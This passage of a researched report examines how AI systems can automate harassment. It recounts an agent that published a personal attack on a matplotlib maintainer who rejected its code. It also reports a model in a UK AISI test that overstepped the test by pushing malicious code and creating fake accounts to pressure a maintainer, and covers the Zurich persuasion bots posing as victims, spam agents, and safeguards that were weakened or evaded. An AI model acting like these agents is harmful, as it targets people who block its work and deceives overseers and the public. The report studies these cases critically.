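| Chinese "cyber special operations", exposed 2026 | Possibly. Its part in writing the abuse is unclear. | Not shown | Yes | Yes | Arguably. The operators also targeted dissidents' families. |
| Attempted insults against Li Ying, exposed 2026 | Refused | Not shown, though the users asked for code to automate accounts | Yes | Several | Not known |
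| Iranian agent accounts, 2026 | Yes, for political posts | Yes | Partly. The agents tagged journalists and politicians. | Not known | No sign of it |
| Cambodian romance scam, exposed 2026 | Yes, for fraud | Partly. Staff also wrote to the victims. | Partly. Advertisements selected the audience. | Yes, possibly hundreds at a time | Not known |

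## Can an AI agent attack someone without being told to?

An AI agent can attack someone when nobody has asked it to. This probably happened in February 2026, when an agent published an article attacking a volunteer programmer who had rejected its code. Only the agent's anonymous operator knows for certain what instructions it had. Stronger evidence comes from a British government test that July, in which a model created fake accounts to pressure another programmer.

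### The matplotlib incident

Matplotlib is a free library for drawing charts in the programming language Python, with about 130 million downloads a month. Scott Shambaugh is one of the volunteers who maintain it. *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (Shambaugh, 2026) describes a surge of poor contributions from people using AI. In response, the maintainers had required a human to take part in any new code and show that they understand it.

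In February, an account on GitHub, a site where programmers share and discuss code, proposed a change that would make matplotlib slightly faster. The account, crabby-rathbun, belonged to "MJ Rathbun", an agent running on OpenClaw. Shambaugh rejected the change because the agent's website identified it as an AI and the task was for human contributors. He had prepared the task as an easy first job for new programmers, and preparing it took him longer than making the change himself would have.

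The agent then looked up Shambaugh's record on the project. It found that he had made at least seven speed improvements, including one of 25%, whereas its own change made the operation 36% faster. On 11 February it wrote a blog post of about 1,100 words based on this comparison, titled "Gatekeeping in Open Source: The Scott Shambaugh Story". In it, the agent accused him of prejudice and hypocrisy, and claimed that he was protecting his "little fiefdom" and felt threatened by an AI that could do his work. According to Shambaugh, the agent also presented invented details as fact and used personal information from elsewhere on the internet.

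The agent posted a link to the article under the closed request, addressing Shambaugh by his username. It also wrote that his prejudice was hurting matplotlib, as the programmer and blogger Willison (2026) records.

The agent posted its own log of the episode, *Two Hours of War* (Rathbun, 2026), the same day. The log has a section headed "Counterattack" and describes the first article as "scathing". It also lists what the agent planned to do next, such as watching for a response from Shambaugh and recording future incidents to build a case for the rights of AI contributors. One of its lessons is that research into a person's past work can serve as a weapon, so the first article was not a clumsy attempt at technical feedback.

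Later that day the agent apologised. According to Longterm Wiki, an online reference site, the agent admitted in a third post that it had broken the project's code of conduct, and in a comment to the maintainers it called its earlier response "inappropriate and personal". It also promised to read a project's policies before contributing. Shambaugh says the attack stayed online after the apology, though Longterm Wiki reports that it later disappeared or was renamed. The agent went on submitting code to other projects. The maintainers eventually locked the discussion after more than 180 comments.

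About a quarter of the comments Shambaugh saw online took the agent's side, usually where someone had linked to the agent's blog rather than to his account or the full discussion. His figure is an impression, not a systematic count, but the article seems to have persuaded some people who read it alone. Some readers asked why he hadn't accepted good code. He replied that the task existed to teach beginners, and that the maintainers had since decided the improvement was too fragile to be worth making.

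Within days of the agent's post, the reputable technology news site Ars Technica added to the false material about Shambaugh by covering the story with quotations he had never said or written. It withdrew the article and admitted that AI had produced the quotations.

### What the operator said

The operator came forward anonymously six days after the attack. In a statement that Shambaugh published, the operator called the agent a kind of "social experiment" to see whether it could contribute to scientific software. The agent ran on an isolated virtual machine with its own accounts. It switched between models from several companies, so no single company could see everything it did.

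The operator had told the agent to set its own recurring reminders to find projects, submit fixes and answer comments. The operator had also told it to blog often about its work, so that he or she could read the blog instead of receiving messages. Most of the operator's messages were five to ten words long. When the agent reported a comment on its code, the operator usually told it to respond without asking first.

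The operator denied telling the agent to attack Shambaugh or reading the article before it was published. Shambaugh's copy of the statement also includes the line "I did tell it what to say or how to respond", but the context suggests that a "not" is missing. According to the operator, their only reply when the agent passed on the angry reactions was "you should act more professional". The Decoder reported that the operator also apologised, though Shambaugh found the apology half-hearted. Shambaugh asked the operator to shut the agent down, and its GitHub account then became inactive.

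### The personality file

An OpenClaw agent reads its persona from a file called SOUL.md at the start of each session. The default version contains instructions to be helpful, have opinions and try to solve problems before asking for help, along with an invitation to change the file as the agent learns who it is.

MJ Rathbun's version was more combative. It described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and included instructions to hold strong opinions, champion free speech, stand its ground when it was right, and not let humans or other AIs bully or intimidate it. The file did not mention harassment or revenge, and Shambaugh found no sign of a jailbreak, a trick for getting a model past its safeguards. It also included instructions not to be an "asshole" or leak private information, but described everything else as "fair game".

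These instructions could still lead to an attack. A language model tends to continue in the character that its instructions describe. This character had extraordinary abilities and did not back down, and a human had just refused its work because it was an AI agent. An indignant reply fits that character better than polite acceptance. The line about bullies made it easy to treat Shambaugh as one, and the instruction to be resourceful made the agent more likely to research him. The agent also had instructions to blog about its dealings on GitHub, so its reply became a public article that nobody had checked.

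Shambaugh thinks that even the milder default wording could have produced this result. The agent might have treated the refusal as an attack on its identity and its goal of being helpful, and an angry article is a resourceful and opinionated response.

This explanation is plausible, but it comes after the fact. The agent dealt with other projects too, and Shambaugh knows of no other attack, so the file didn't make an attack inevitable. A better test would be to give a model the same file and refusal many times and count the attacks. The operator switched between models, so it is hard to know which one to test.

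It's also unclear who wrote the file. Some lines contain mistakes that look human, such as "Your a scientific programming God!", while others read like AI writing. The operator didn't know when the lines about standing firm and free speech had appeared or changed, and said that the agent had spent time early on at Moltbook, the social network for AI agents. The agent may have written part of its own instructions. If so, the attack would have been harder for the operator to foresee, but the operator still chose to let the agent rewrite its own personality unsupervised.

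### Did the agent act on its own?

The best digital evidence is the agent's public activity on GitHub, which Shambaugh collected with help from a reader, Robert Lehmann. The account was active at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours, from Tuesday evening to Friday morning. It published the attack eight hours into this period.

No single person works like that, so software was almost certainly running the account. A model also seems to have written the posts. The agent researched Shambaugh and produced posts of about 1,000 words in quick succession, faster than a person could have by hand. The posts had many familiar marks of AI writing, whereas the operator's statement rambled, contained spelling mistakes and used a different kind of apostrophe.

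None of this rules out a human instruction. The record covers only what the agent did on GitHub, so it would not show a private message from the operator, who could have sent a one-sentence request in the seventh hour and done nothing more. Although the 59 hours are strong evidence that no human wrote the article, they are only weak evidence that nobody asked for it.

The evidence on that point comes mostly from the operator, who had good reason to play down their own part. The agent published a personality file that matched the operator's copy except for some missing lines at the end, and it commented that guidance had come only after the incident. Neither the file nor the comment is independent confirmation, because the operator controlled the agent and could post on its blog. The comment was also confused, since the agent claimed at one point to have deployed itself.

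Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent acted without the operator's direction or approval, a 20% chance that the operator ordered or approved the attack, and a 5% chance that a person wrote the text or prompted it by hand in an ordinary chat.

Some readers of Shambaugh's blog doubted that the agent had acted on its own. One thought the article's tone was too different from that of the agent's other posts, and suspected that the operator had been role-playing through the agent and had taken the rejection personally. Another thought it far more likely that a person wanted to punish Shambaugh. This commenter added that the fact that a model wrote the article proves little, because the operator might have needed to ask only for an emotional argument against discrimination, not for an attack on anyone.

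People sometimes pass off their own behaviour as an agent's. Shambaugh cites an early Tsinghua University estimate that humans posing as bots produced 54% of the activity on Moltbook. A financial motive was also possible, since somebody created a RATHBUN cryptocurrency within two hours of the story taking off on the forum Hacker News, though Shambaugh suspects it was created by opportunists with no connection to the agent.

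His odds are a personal judgement, and the evidence doesn't support much precision, but his ranking seems right. The operator had little reason to expect that a quarrel over a minor code change would become famous, and the setup they described was enough to make such an article possible. But the agent was only partly independent, since the operator gave it a combative character and a place to publish, then repeatedly told it to respond without asking.

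Shambaugh argues that whether the agent was told to attack him matters less than people think, because either a person can now easily order such an attack or an agent can produce one unasked. This is reasonable for anyone worried about future attacks, but the answer matters more when deciding whether the operator bullied him.

### Why it is not clearly cyberbullying

The incident doesn't fit the usual definition of cyberbullying well, mainly because nobody has shown that a person wanted to hurt Shambaugh. The operator left the agent running for six days afterwards. Shambaugh suspects the operator wanted to see how the experiment would turn out, which would be callous but different from wanting to hurt him.

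The attack also had one target, unlike the support-group example, and was mainly public text. Shambaugh didn't receive a stream of insults, and the agent apologised within a day. But strangers kept reading and discussing the article, which might count as repetition under the UNESCO Chair's broader definition.

The balance of power is harder to judge. The agent could write long posts at any hour at almost no cost to the operator. But Shambaugh was unusually well prepared. He knew the author was an agent, so he didn't fear that an obsessive stranger might come after him. He had removed his personal information from data brokers, and he had the time and knowledge to publish his own account quickly.

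"Harassment" is a better description, at least in the everyday sense. The article was unwanted, named him, attacked his character and could humiliate him regardless of what the operator intended.

### Later incidents

In March 2026 Wikipedia's volunteer editors blocked TomWikiAssist, an agent that had been writing and editing articles. According to Gizmodo, it had run bot scripts without approval, and the agent accepted on its own blog that the block was fair. But 404 Media's *An AI Agent Was Banned From Creating Wikipedia Articles* quotes the agent's objection that editors had interrogated it about whether it was "real enough" to have chosen its own topics. The Wikipedian's *TomWikiAssist* reports that it also filed a conduct complaint against human editors.

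The case of the AI agent blocked by Wikipedia is weaker evidence of unprompted hostility. The agent's operator, Bryan Jacobs, said he might have suggested that it write about the episode, according to Particle.news' *Wikipedia Blocks AI Agent as Editors Enforce New Ban on LLM-Written Text*. The agent's complaints also seem to have been mainly about the block and how editors handled it.

The July test was more serious. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, was measuring the hacking ability of Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, by having it try to retrieve data from a simulated network. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the test and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst case, described by AISI (2026), the model submitted malicious code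 to an unrelated project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. AISI says that no real-world harm resulted.

In this case, the investigators could examine the model's reasoning and rerun the task, so the evidence doesn't depend on an anonymous operator's word. But the conditions were unusual. The testers had asked for hacking, switched off the safeguards against it and allowed internet access. Constantin (2026) reports in *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers* that a mistake in the instructions also made the intended solution impossible.

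*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) repeated the situation in simulations. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was attacking were part of the test. It also frequently attacked in situations where it answered, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies gave similar results, though the problem was especially prominent in Mythos 5.

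In both this test and the matplotlib incident, the agent pressured a person who could accept or refuse its code. An agent may target whoever is blocking its task, rather than choosing someone because of who they are, as a bully may. If that pattern holds, maintainers, moderators and others who approve or reject agents' work are at particular risk.

Agents can also become a nuisance without hostility. In September 2026, agents from iLands, a platform where people create AI agents that look for paid work, sent unsolicited emails to journalists, lawyers and academics. *AI Agent Platform Reinvents Spam, Floods Inboxes Worldwide* (Koebler, 2026) reports that Jeff Sebo, a philosopher at New York University, received about 40 in a week. Nearly all began by mentioning his research on AI consciousness and related subjects, and most asked for a donation or paid work. In Tedium's *The Worst Spam Emails*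 (2026), a freelancer describes getting more than a dozen emails in three days offering to do his research for about $25. He found them insulting because the agents were competing for his work.

Some of the emails also played on readers' sympathy. *AI Has Learned to Panhandle* (Tangermann, 2026) describes one agent with a profile picture that looked like a child. The agent wrote that every action drained its budget, so it had to find work to survive.

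The founder of iLands, Kaixin Tang, apologised to Sebo and said a review had found no "human orchestration" behind the emails. But the company had built a system in which agents needed money and could contact strangers to get it. It then added an unsubscribe option and said it was considering limits on how often agents could write and checks to stop several agents from contacting the same person.

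These were emails rather than social media messages, and they were closer to spam than to abuse. But in August iLands announced that more than 700 of its agents had their own accounts on X.

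## What does automation change for the people targeted?

Automation lets one operator abuse hundreds of people for a few dollars a day and tailor the messages to each of them. It also weakens some of the usual ways of coping with a bully. It is harder to say how much the abuse hurts, because nearly all the research on harm is about bullying by humans.

### The cost of a campaign

If a person needs two minutes to read a member's latest post and write something cruel about it, the 2,000 daily messages in the support-group example would take about 67 hours, roughly a day's work for eight people. At the US federal minimum wage of $7.25 an hour, that labor would cost about $480 a day.

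The cost of a model's text depends on how many tokens, or pieces of words, the model reads and writes. If each request contains 1,500 words of instructions and history, and each answer has 50 words, the 2,000 messages use about four million tokens. Prices vary widely between models, but at an assumed $1 per million tokens, the text would cost about $4 a day, or one cent per member. A model 20 times as expensive would still cost a sixth as much as the human writers. An operator who runs an open-weight model at home pays for a computer and electricity instead. In either case, the operator also has to obtain 40 accounts and keep them running, which may well cost more than the text.

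Without a model, one person working full time at the same pace could write 240 messages a day, enough for 48 members. To reach all 400, he would have to find seven or eight other people willing to harass sick people, and any of them might refuse, lose interest or go to the police. Governments can pay staff to do this, as the Chinese "cyber special operations" apparently did, but someone with a private grudge usually can't afford to.

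Scale affects who becomes a target. An abuser with limited time has to be selective and often picks someone he knows, but if another target costs a cent a day, he can add strangers. Scale alone doesn't make Maya's day worse, since she receives five messages whether the abuser has 400 targets or only her. But he can also target everyone in her group at once, and then the people she would normally ask for comfort are dealing with abuse of their own.

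### Private traits from public posts

A bully who wanted to say something personal used to have to know the target or spend time reading about her, but a language model can now do that reading.

Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Profile Inference with Language Model Agents*, tested how much a system of language models could work out about people who post under made-up names. They used the public histories of 250 Reddit users, who averaged 857 posts and comments each. The system produced about 86 personal attributes per user, including health conditions and relationships. Some came from indirect clues, such as when a user hinted at his height by worrying about whether he would fit into a small sports car. The system was more than 120 times faster than human profilers and cost about a fiftieth as much.

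Two of the researchers checked a sample of 1,000 attributes. They agreed with all those the system had scored 4 or 5 out of 5 for confidence, which was 98% of the total. Because they didn't know who the users were, their agreement shows that the conclusions were reasonable readings of the posts, but some could still be false.

In *Hidden Signals in Language*, Agarwalla and Sayer (2026) trained much simpler programs, basic classifiers, on Reddit comments and found statistically significant signs of legally protected characteristics. The results varied between Reddit communities, and a pattern across many comments can still be unreliable for judging one person.

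Mistakes matter less to a harasser than to most people who profile others. If the program wrongly guesses that Maya is divorced, she may be puzzled, but the operator loses almost nothing, and the program can try something else in the next message. The operator hardly needs to guess in a support group, where Maya's membership suggests that she has an eating disorder and she has mentioned her sister herself.

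### The r/changemyview experiment

The best-known test of personalised chatbot replies on real people took place on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum with almost four million users. People post an opinion, invite others to argue against it, and award a "delta" to any reply that changes their mind. From November 2024 to March 2025, a research team linked to the University of Zurich secretly joined these debates, using accounts that posted comments written by language models.

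The team's anonymous draft, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), describes three kinds of reply, which the researchers assigned to posts at random:

- For a generic reply, the model saw only the post.
- For a personalised reply, it also received the poster's likely gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics, which another model had guessed from their last 100 posts and comments.
- For a "community aligned" reply, the researchers used a model further trained on comments that had earned deltas.

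A researcher reviewed every comment, so the accounts were only partly automated. The team replied to 1,061 posts and analysed the 478 that weren't later deleted. Personalised replies earned a delta 18% of the time, generic replies 17% and community-aligned replies 9%, compared with 3% for replies by ordinary users.

The difference between 18% and 17% is well within the margin of error, so knowing the poster's traits seems to have added little. This is only slightly reassuring about harassment, because a good argument about teachers' pay can persuade readers of any age, while a remark about Maya's sister may hurt because it is about her sister. Even the generic replies weren't completely impersonal, since the model's input included the person's post.

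#### Invented identities

Counts of the comments differ. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* reports more than 1,700, and The Decoder reports 1,783. The archive that the forum's moderators released with Reddit's permission contains 1,532 comments from 33 accounts.

In some comments the bots claimed to be a rape victim, a trauma counsellor, a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter, or a patient whom a foreign hospital had treated badly. Jaidka and Ahmed (2026), in *How Far Did They Go?*, used a language model to label the archive and found that the bots claimed an identity of this general kind, such as a profession or a past trauma, in 43% of the comments and referred to the other person's identity in 46%. The second figure is less sinister than it sounds because the labels include passing mentions of groups such as teenagers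 or American tourists.

According to the draft, no user raised the concern that AI had written the comments. Reddit had removed some of the accounts for breaking its terms but said it hadn't known about the experiment. The researchers told the moderators about it in March 2025, after four months of posting, and the moderators told the users on 26 April.

#### The ethical dispute

In a statement preserved in the AI Incident Database as *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments* (2025), the moderators objected that nobody had consented and that the forum bans undisclosed AI. They also accused the researchers of switching from values-based arguments, which the university's ethics committee had reviewed, to personalised ones without consulting the committee again. They saw no need for the experiment, since OpenAI had recently studied persuasion with a downloaded copy of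 the forum.

The researchers answered that telling users would have made the study impossible, that they had checked each comment for harm, and that the subject was important enough to justify breaking the rule. The university gave the lead researcher a formal warning but at first defended publication, saying the findings were important and the risks minimal. Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado, disagreed about the risks and called the study "one of the worst violations of research ethics I've ever seen" in Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025).

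According to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*, the ethics committee had advised the researchers beforehand to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible and follow the platform's rules fully. This advice wasn't binding. After Reddit threatened legal action, the researchers decided not to publish. Swissinfo's *How a fake news study tested ethical research boundaries* reports that they later apologised. The university said the lead researcher had left in September 2024, before the study began, and that responsibility lay with the researchers.

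The researchers were right that a downloaded copy can't show whether real users would notice a bot. But they could have tested this without having a bot pose as a rape victim in a discussion that real victims might be reading.

The bots' comments in the experiment were mostly ordinary debate, and the posters had asked for counterarguments, though not from software, so this wasn't harassment. It is relevant to harassment because people accepted the bots as human for months, even when the bots described painful experiences. Sara Gilbert, who directs research at Cornell University's Citizens and Technology Lab, asked whether users would still trust that they weren't talking to bots. The same doubt would do more damage in a support group, where people confide in strangers because they have been through something similar. If Maya found out that one sympathetic member was a bot, she might stop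 confiding in the real ones, even if the bot had never insulted her.

### Why support groups and teenagers are exposed

A support group has to be easy to find, or the people who need it won't join. Its name often states the illness, and members describe their worst days because that is what the group is for. Made-up names encourage this openness, as Du and colleagues point out, but they make it easier for an impostor to join. Moderators can question newcomers or turn away new accounts, but someone who has just received a frightening diagnosis may also have a new account and may not want to answer questions.

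Teenagers are easy to find because many post publicly about their school, team or friends. Much of the abuse they receive is out of adults' sight. *Effectively Detecting and Responding to Online Harassment with Large Language Models* (Lu, Ishfaq and colleagues, 2025) cites several studies in which cyberbullying was more common in private messages than in public, and another in which students rarely reported abusive messages.

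Lu and colleagues studied 80,056 Instagram messages donated by 26 people aged 12 to 18. They found that a single message often lacked the context to show whether it was harassment, so they also gave their detection system the 50 messages before it. A parent who glances at a child's phone has the same difficulty. If the abuse comes from several accounts, even reading one conversation in full may not reveal it.

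Fewer than 30% of young adults who witness cyberbullying intervene in any way, and those who do mostly take passive steps such as flagging a post, according to Yang, Jia and colleagues (2026) in *Attention*. Bystanders' silence can leave the victim feeling isolated and encourage the bully.

Yang and colleagues also watched 34 young adults use a simulated social network on which language models played bullies, victims and onlookers. Some participants repeatedly scrolled past abuse they could recognise. Others confused the victim with the bully for up to 30 minutes, even while messaging them. The participants knew that the characters were fictional, so they may have cared less than they would on a real site. But the simulated bullies were easier to identify than 40 accounts taking turns to harass someone would be.

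### Answering back

People who give advice on coping with a bully usually assume that the bully is a person. One study that Lu and colleagues cite found that the most helpful responses were retaliating, ignoring the abuse, blocking the sender and seeking support. Warnings and patient correction were among the least helpful.

A connected chatbot weakens most of the responses that work. A program doesn't get embarrassed when Maya hits back or bored when she ignores it, and blocking one account leaves the others active. Automation probably affects seeking support the least, provided Maya has people outside the group to turn to.

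Language models can also help the target. Lu and colleagues had one suggest replies to the harassing messages in their collection, and human raters found the suggestions more helpful than the teenagers' actual replies. Such a tool might help someone answer a classmate, but using it to answer a connected chatbot might only prolong the exchange.

### How common and how harmful is cyberbullying?

Cyberbullying was common before language models could automate it. Pei and colleagues cite a 2024 report in which 26.5% of students had experienced it in the previous 30 days, more than in earlier years. Estimates for adults range from 10% to 60%, depending on the country and the group. In a 2021 Pew Research Center survey cited by Lu and colleagues, 41% of Americans said they had experienced some form of online harassment, which is a wider category than cyberbullying.

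The 2021 survey came before ChatGPT, and none of these figures separate abuse by people from abuse by software, so they can't show whether chatbots have made the problem worse.

Researchers have linked cyberbullying to depression, anxiety and suicidal thoughts in both teenagers and adults. Studies of online harassment also report headaches, stomach aches and, among academics, self-censorship. The abuse may not have caused all of these problems, since someone who is already depressed may be an easier target. Still, repeated cruelty probably does some harm, and a person in treatment for an eating disorder has particular reason to fear remarks about food.

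This evidence probably applies to a connected chatbot as long as the target believes a person is writing to her, because she sees and believes the same things as she would if one were. It is less clear how well it applies once she knows about the software, or when the abuse seems to come from 40 people instead of one or two.

### Does abuse hurt less when a machine writes it?

In most cases the target won't know that a chatbot wrote the abuse. Pei and colleagues showed 363 American adults two abusive messages each, one by a person and one by Llama 2, an open-weight model that had imitated human examples. Participants attributed 278 of the human messages and 280 of the AI messages to a person. Only 31 people correctly identified the AI message. Many participants assumed that AI writing is neutral and unemotional, so they took anger or prejudice as a sign of a human author.

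Before they knew that AI was involved, participants also rated how the messages made them feel. Each person saw one of three types of abuse. The human and AI versions got similar ratings for sexist and racist messages, but the AI version got worse ratings for general abuse. For that version, 76% said it would make them uncomfortable and 79% considered it severe, compared with 61% and 57% for the human version. Participants were also more likely to say they would report the AI version.

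Llama 2 may simply have written clearer and more complete insults than the tweets it imitated, so this result doesn't mean that models are generally crueller than people. The study also tested only Llama 2, which is an old model.

Pei and colleagues then told participants which message AI had written and asked again how they would feel about receiving it. The share who would be uncomfortable fell from about 75% to 64% for sexist messages, from 76% to 70% for general abuse, and by one percentage point for racist messages. Only the change for sexist messages was statistically significant. One participant said it would feel better if AI had written the message, but most participants still disliked the messages.

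The effect of knowing about the AI may be even smaller than this drop suggests. Participants were judging a message they had already read, and some may have guessed what the researchers expected. The study had no comparison group that answered twice without learning about the AI. The messages were also hypothetical and unrelated to the participants' own lives, so the study provides little evidence of how Maya would feel after a week of remarks about her lunch.

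Among the 99 people who saw racist messages, those who had experienced cyberbullying more than once in the past year were more comfortable with the AI message. Pei and colleagues suggest that earlier abuse may have dulled their reaction. But 95% of this group were white, so many were probably reading abuse aimed at other people. People who have become used to abuse may also still be harmed by it.

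#### Exclusion by a computer

Two studies published in 2004 by the psychologists Lisa Zadro, Kipling Williams and Rick Richardson suggest that people can react to a machine much as they would to a person. Participants played Cyberball, a simple computer game in which players throw a ball to each other. Those left out by the other players reported a weaker sense of belonging, control, self-esteem and meaningful existence. They reacted about as strongly when they believed a computer controlled the other players as when they believed the players were people. In the second study, it also made little difference whether they thought the others were following a script.

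Cyberball experiments show that being excluded from a trivial game for a few minutes can hurt even when people know a machine is responsible. People may react before they consider who or what excluded them, and considering it afterwards might help them recover faster. The experiments don't measure the effects of insults over several weeks.

#### People who knew they were talking to a chatbot

The closest evidence from real abuse by chatbots comes from users of Replika, a companion chatbot. *AI-induced Sexual Harassment* (Namvarpour, Pauwels and Razi, 2025) studied Google Play Store reviews in which users complained of unwanted sexual behaviour by the chatbot. According to Drexel University's *What Happens When a Companion Chatbot Crosses the Line?*, the chatbot continued even when users said "no" or had set it up as a sibling or mentor. The researchers concluded that users' reactions resembled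 those of people sexually harassed online by humans.

These users knew that Replika was a machine, and many were upset anyway. But the researchers read reviews and didn't measure anyone's mental health, and people who write a complaint are probably more upset than those who just delete the app. Replika's users had chosen to talk to it, and some relied on it, so its behaviour may have felt like a betrayal. Maya would have no such relationship with the accounts that insult her.

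Zhang (2024) and five colleagues analysed 35,390 excerpts from Replika conversations that users had shared on Reddit. They found six kinds of harmful behaviour, including verbal abuse and hate as well as harassment and violence. This supports the complaints in the reviews, but users chose which excerpts to share, so the collection can't show how often the chatbot behaved this way.

#### The person behind the machine

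The Replika users and Pei's participants had no reason to think that anyone had targeted them. But in Maya's case, an operator picked her group and told the software to demean its members, and learning that a machine wrote the messages wouldn't change that.

Learning that the accounts are automated might still help Maya. She would know that 40 people don't despise her, and that no stranger spent the evening thinking about her lunch. Shambaugh, the matplotlib volunteer, was less afraid because he knew that an agent had written the article about him. But it could also make things worse if Maya realises that one person has built a system to hurt her and keeps notes on her family. Automation was hardly a comfort to the professor whom Florence's chatbots imitated, because the strangers who received her address were real.

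A better experiment would tell some people that a chatbot had insulted them by accident, and others that someone had directed it to insult them. If the second group felt much worse, telling targets that a message came from AI would do little good unless they also learned whether someone had directed it.

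## How far can the model's developer prevent it?

The developer of a hosted model can stop some abuse before it reaches the target, but it can't stop an operator who is willing to switch to another model. The developer can train the model to refuse abusive requests, forbid harassment in its terms of use, and monitor for customers who break the rules and close their accounts. Monitoring works best against someone like the support-group operator, who sends thousands of requests. If he runs an open-weight model on his own computer, only the refusal training still has any effect, and he can undo it with further training.

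### Training a model to refuse

Developers usually teach a model to refuse requests through examples and ratings. People or other models compare possible answers, and training makes answers like the preferred ones more likely. The model learns a tendency to refuse rather than a fixed rule, so its response can change with the wording of a request and the text around it.

Padhi, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Echoes of Human Malice in Agents*, tested this tendency by having two AI agents talk to each other for up to ten turns. One agent played the victim, and the other played a harasser with a goal, such as frightening the victim. The opening message came from a collection of conversations that the researchers had invented, based on real abusive posts from Instagram and Twitter.

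The experiments used Gemini 2.0 Flash, a hosted model from Google, and Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model from Meta. Another language model sorted the harasser's messages into eight kinds of abuse or marked them as refusals, and two trained people labelled a sample by hand. The table gives the main results for models given only a role and a goal.

| Result | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Llama 3.1 8B |
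|---|---|---|
| Any harassment | 39% | 64% |
| Refusal | 25% | 11% |
| Average turns until the first harassment | 3.7 | 1.4 |
| Insults | 27% | 51% |
| Heated or vulgar attacks | 16% | 39% |
| Curses or exclusion | 20% | 7% |
| Threats or blackmail | 12% | 4% |
| Abuse about race, culture or sexuality | 6% | 9% |
| Sexual harassment | 0.6% | 0.5% |

One conversation can count in several rows because a model can refuse at one point and be abusive at another. Llama usually became abusive almost at once, while Gemini took longer and did so less often. But when Gemini did harass the victim, it made threats in about 31% of cases, compared with 6% for Llama. Deliberately weakening the safeguards raised the overall harassment rate above 95% for both models.

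Insults were far more common than racial or sexual abuse. Padhi and colleagues suggest that developers have concentrated on preventing the abuse that carries the greatest legal and reputational risk, and have done less to prevent ordinary insults. However, the researchers counted how often each kind of abuse appeared, not how often a model refused to produce it, and the difference may partly reflect the fact that most quarrels contain more insults than sexual remarks.

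The results with weakened safeguards help separate these explanations. Racial and similar abuse from Llama rose from 9% to as much as 41% when its safeguards were weakened, so its normal training had probably been limiting that abuse. Sexual harassment stayed below 5% for both models in every condition, which suggests that the invented scenarios rarely led to it in the first place.

Llama's insults also became rarer as a conversation went on, falling from 41% of first turns to 13% of fifth turns. Padhi and colleagues attribute this to refusals and changes of subject. This decline would not help Maya much if most of the messages she receives respond to a new post rather than continue a long exchange.

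The victims in this experiment were language models, and the harasser may have treated the exchange as fiction. A model might refuse more often if its operator told it that Maya was a real patient, but an operator has no reason to do so. Both models are old. Google has since released several newer versions of Gemini, so the Gemini result is a poor guide to how its current models behave. The Llama result is less outdated because anyone who downloaded that model can still run it, and Meta can't recall the copies.

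### Tests of newer models

Newer hosted models do better, though harassment remains a weak point. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) compares four models on difficult conversations built around cases the company's existing models had not handled well. GPT-5.5 followed OpenAI's rules in 82% of the harassment cases, up from 71% for GPT-5.1. All four models scored lower on harassment than on any of the other eight categories.

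This doesn't prove that harassment is the hardest kind of abuse to prevent, since OpenAI may have collected harder examples of it than of, say, extremism. It also doesn't mean that GPT-5.5 produces abuse in 18% of ordinary conversations about bullying.

Using a method it calls experimental, OpenAI estimated that in ordinary use about 0.056% of GPT-5.5's conversation turns, or one in 1,800, might break the company's harassment policy before other safeguards take effect. The figure is low partly because few people ask for abuse, so it is a poor guide to how the model responds to those who do.

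GPT-5.5 is no longer OpenAI's newest model. In September 2026 OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra handled difficult requests more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol while refusing fewer harmless ones. The improvement included serious cases where the danger came from the context rather than an explicit request. A model needs to judge context to recognise harassment made up of many small remarks, but OpenAI's examples of harmful requests to agents were planning violence and committing fraud, not harassment.

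Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 shows how much the model's safety depends on how a customer reaches it. Anthropic sent the model harmful requests in seven languages, covering 16 areas of the company's usage policy. On claude.ai, Anthropic's own chat service, 99.5% of the responses were harmless. Through the API, with no added instructions, 94.7% were harmless, so harmful responses were about 11 times as common.

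The difference comes from safety instructions that Anthropic adds on claude.ai. A connected chatbot normally uses the API, where the operator writes the standing instructions. In its discussion of child safety, Anthropic encourages companies that use the API to add their own safety instructions, but an operator who wants the chatbot to abuse people is unlikely to add them.

These percentages cover all kinds of harmful requests, and the largest weakness involved illegal drugs rather than harassment. Anthropic also marked answers strictly, counting as failures some that discouraged drug use but gave too much practical detail. Anthropic's live service has further protections that the test left out, including automated checks that run while the model answers.

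Abuse remains difficult to prevent in long conversations. Anthropic's reviewers found that Fable 5.1 sometimes helped before it had established what a user wanted, and sometimes gave in on a point it had earlier refused. Anthropic had reported in June that another model, Claude Sonnet 5, tended to raise concerns about a request's purpose earlier in a conversation than previous models did. Asking early matters for a connected chatbot because a later refusal can't undo an abusive message it has already sent.

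A model can also refuse the work that turns separate messages into a campaign. In tests of influence operations, Fable 5.1 helped write legitimate social media messages but declined to draw up a coordinated posting schedule or invent past activity for the accounts. These refusals are useful against an operator who relies on the model for everything, but have less effect on one whose own program already handles the timing and the accounts and uses the model only for text.

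#### When an agent only delivers the abuse

*Agents* that operate a computer can open files and send emails, so they can harass someone by sending abuse they didn't write. *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety* (2026) tests whether they notice what they are sending. In one task, the user asks an agent to copy the contents of a file called "client feedback" into an email and send it to a particular address. The request sounds like ordinary office work, but the file contains abuse, and the agent fails if it sends the email without questioning it.

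Training a model to refuse requests for insults doesn't necessarily prepare it for this task, because nobody asks it to insult anyone. The agent has to read the file, recognise the abuse and connect it with the person at the address. It also has to allow innocent uses of the same text, such as a victim forwarding threats to her lawyer. OpenAI met a similar difficulty when GPT-5.5 scored poorly on hate speech. It found that the low score came from requests to translate hateful text, which its rules allow.

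#### Models that bully their users

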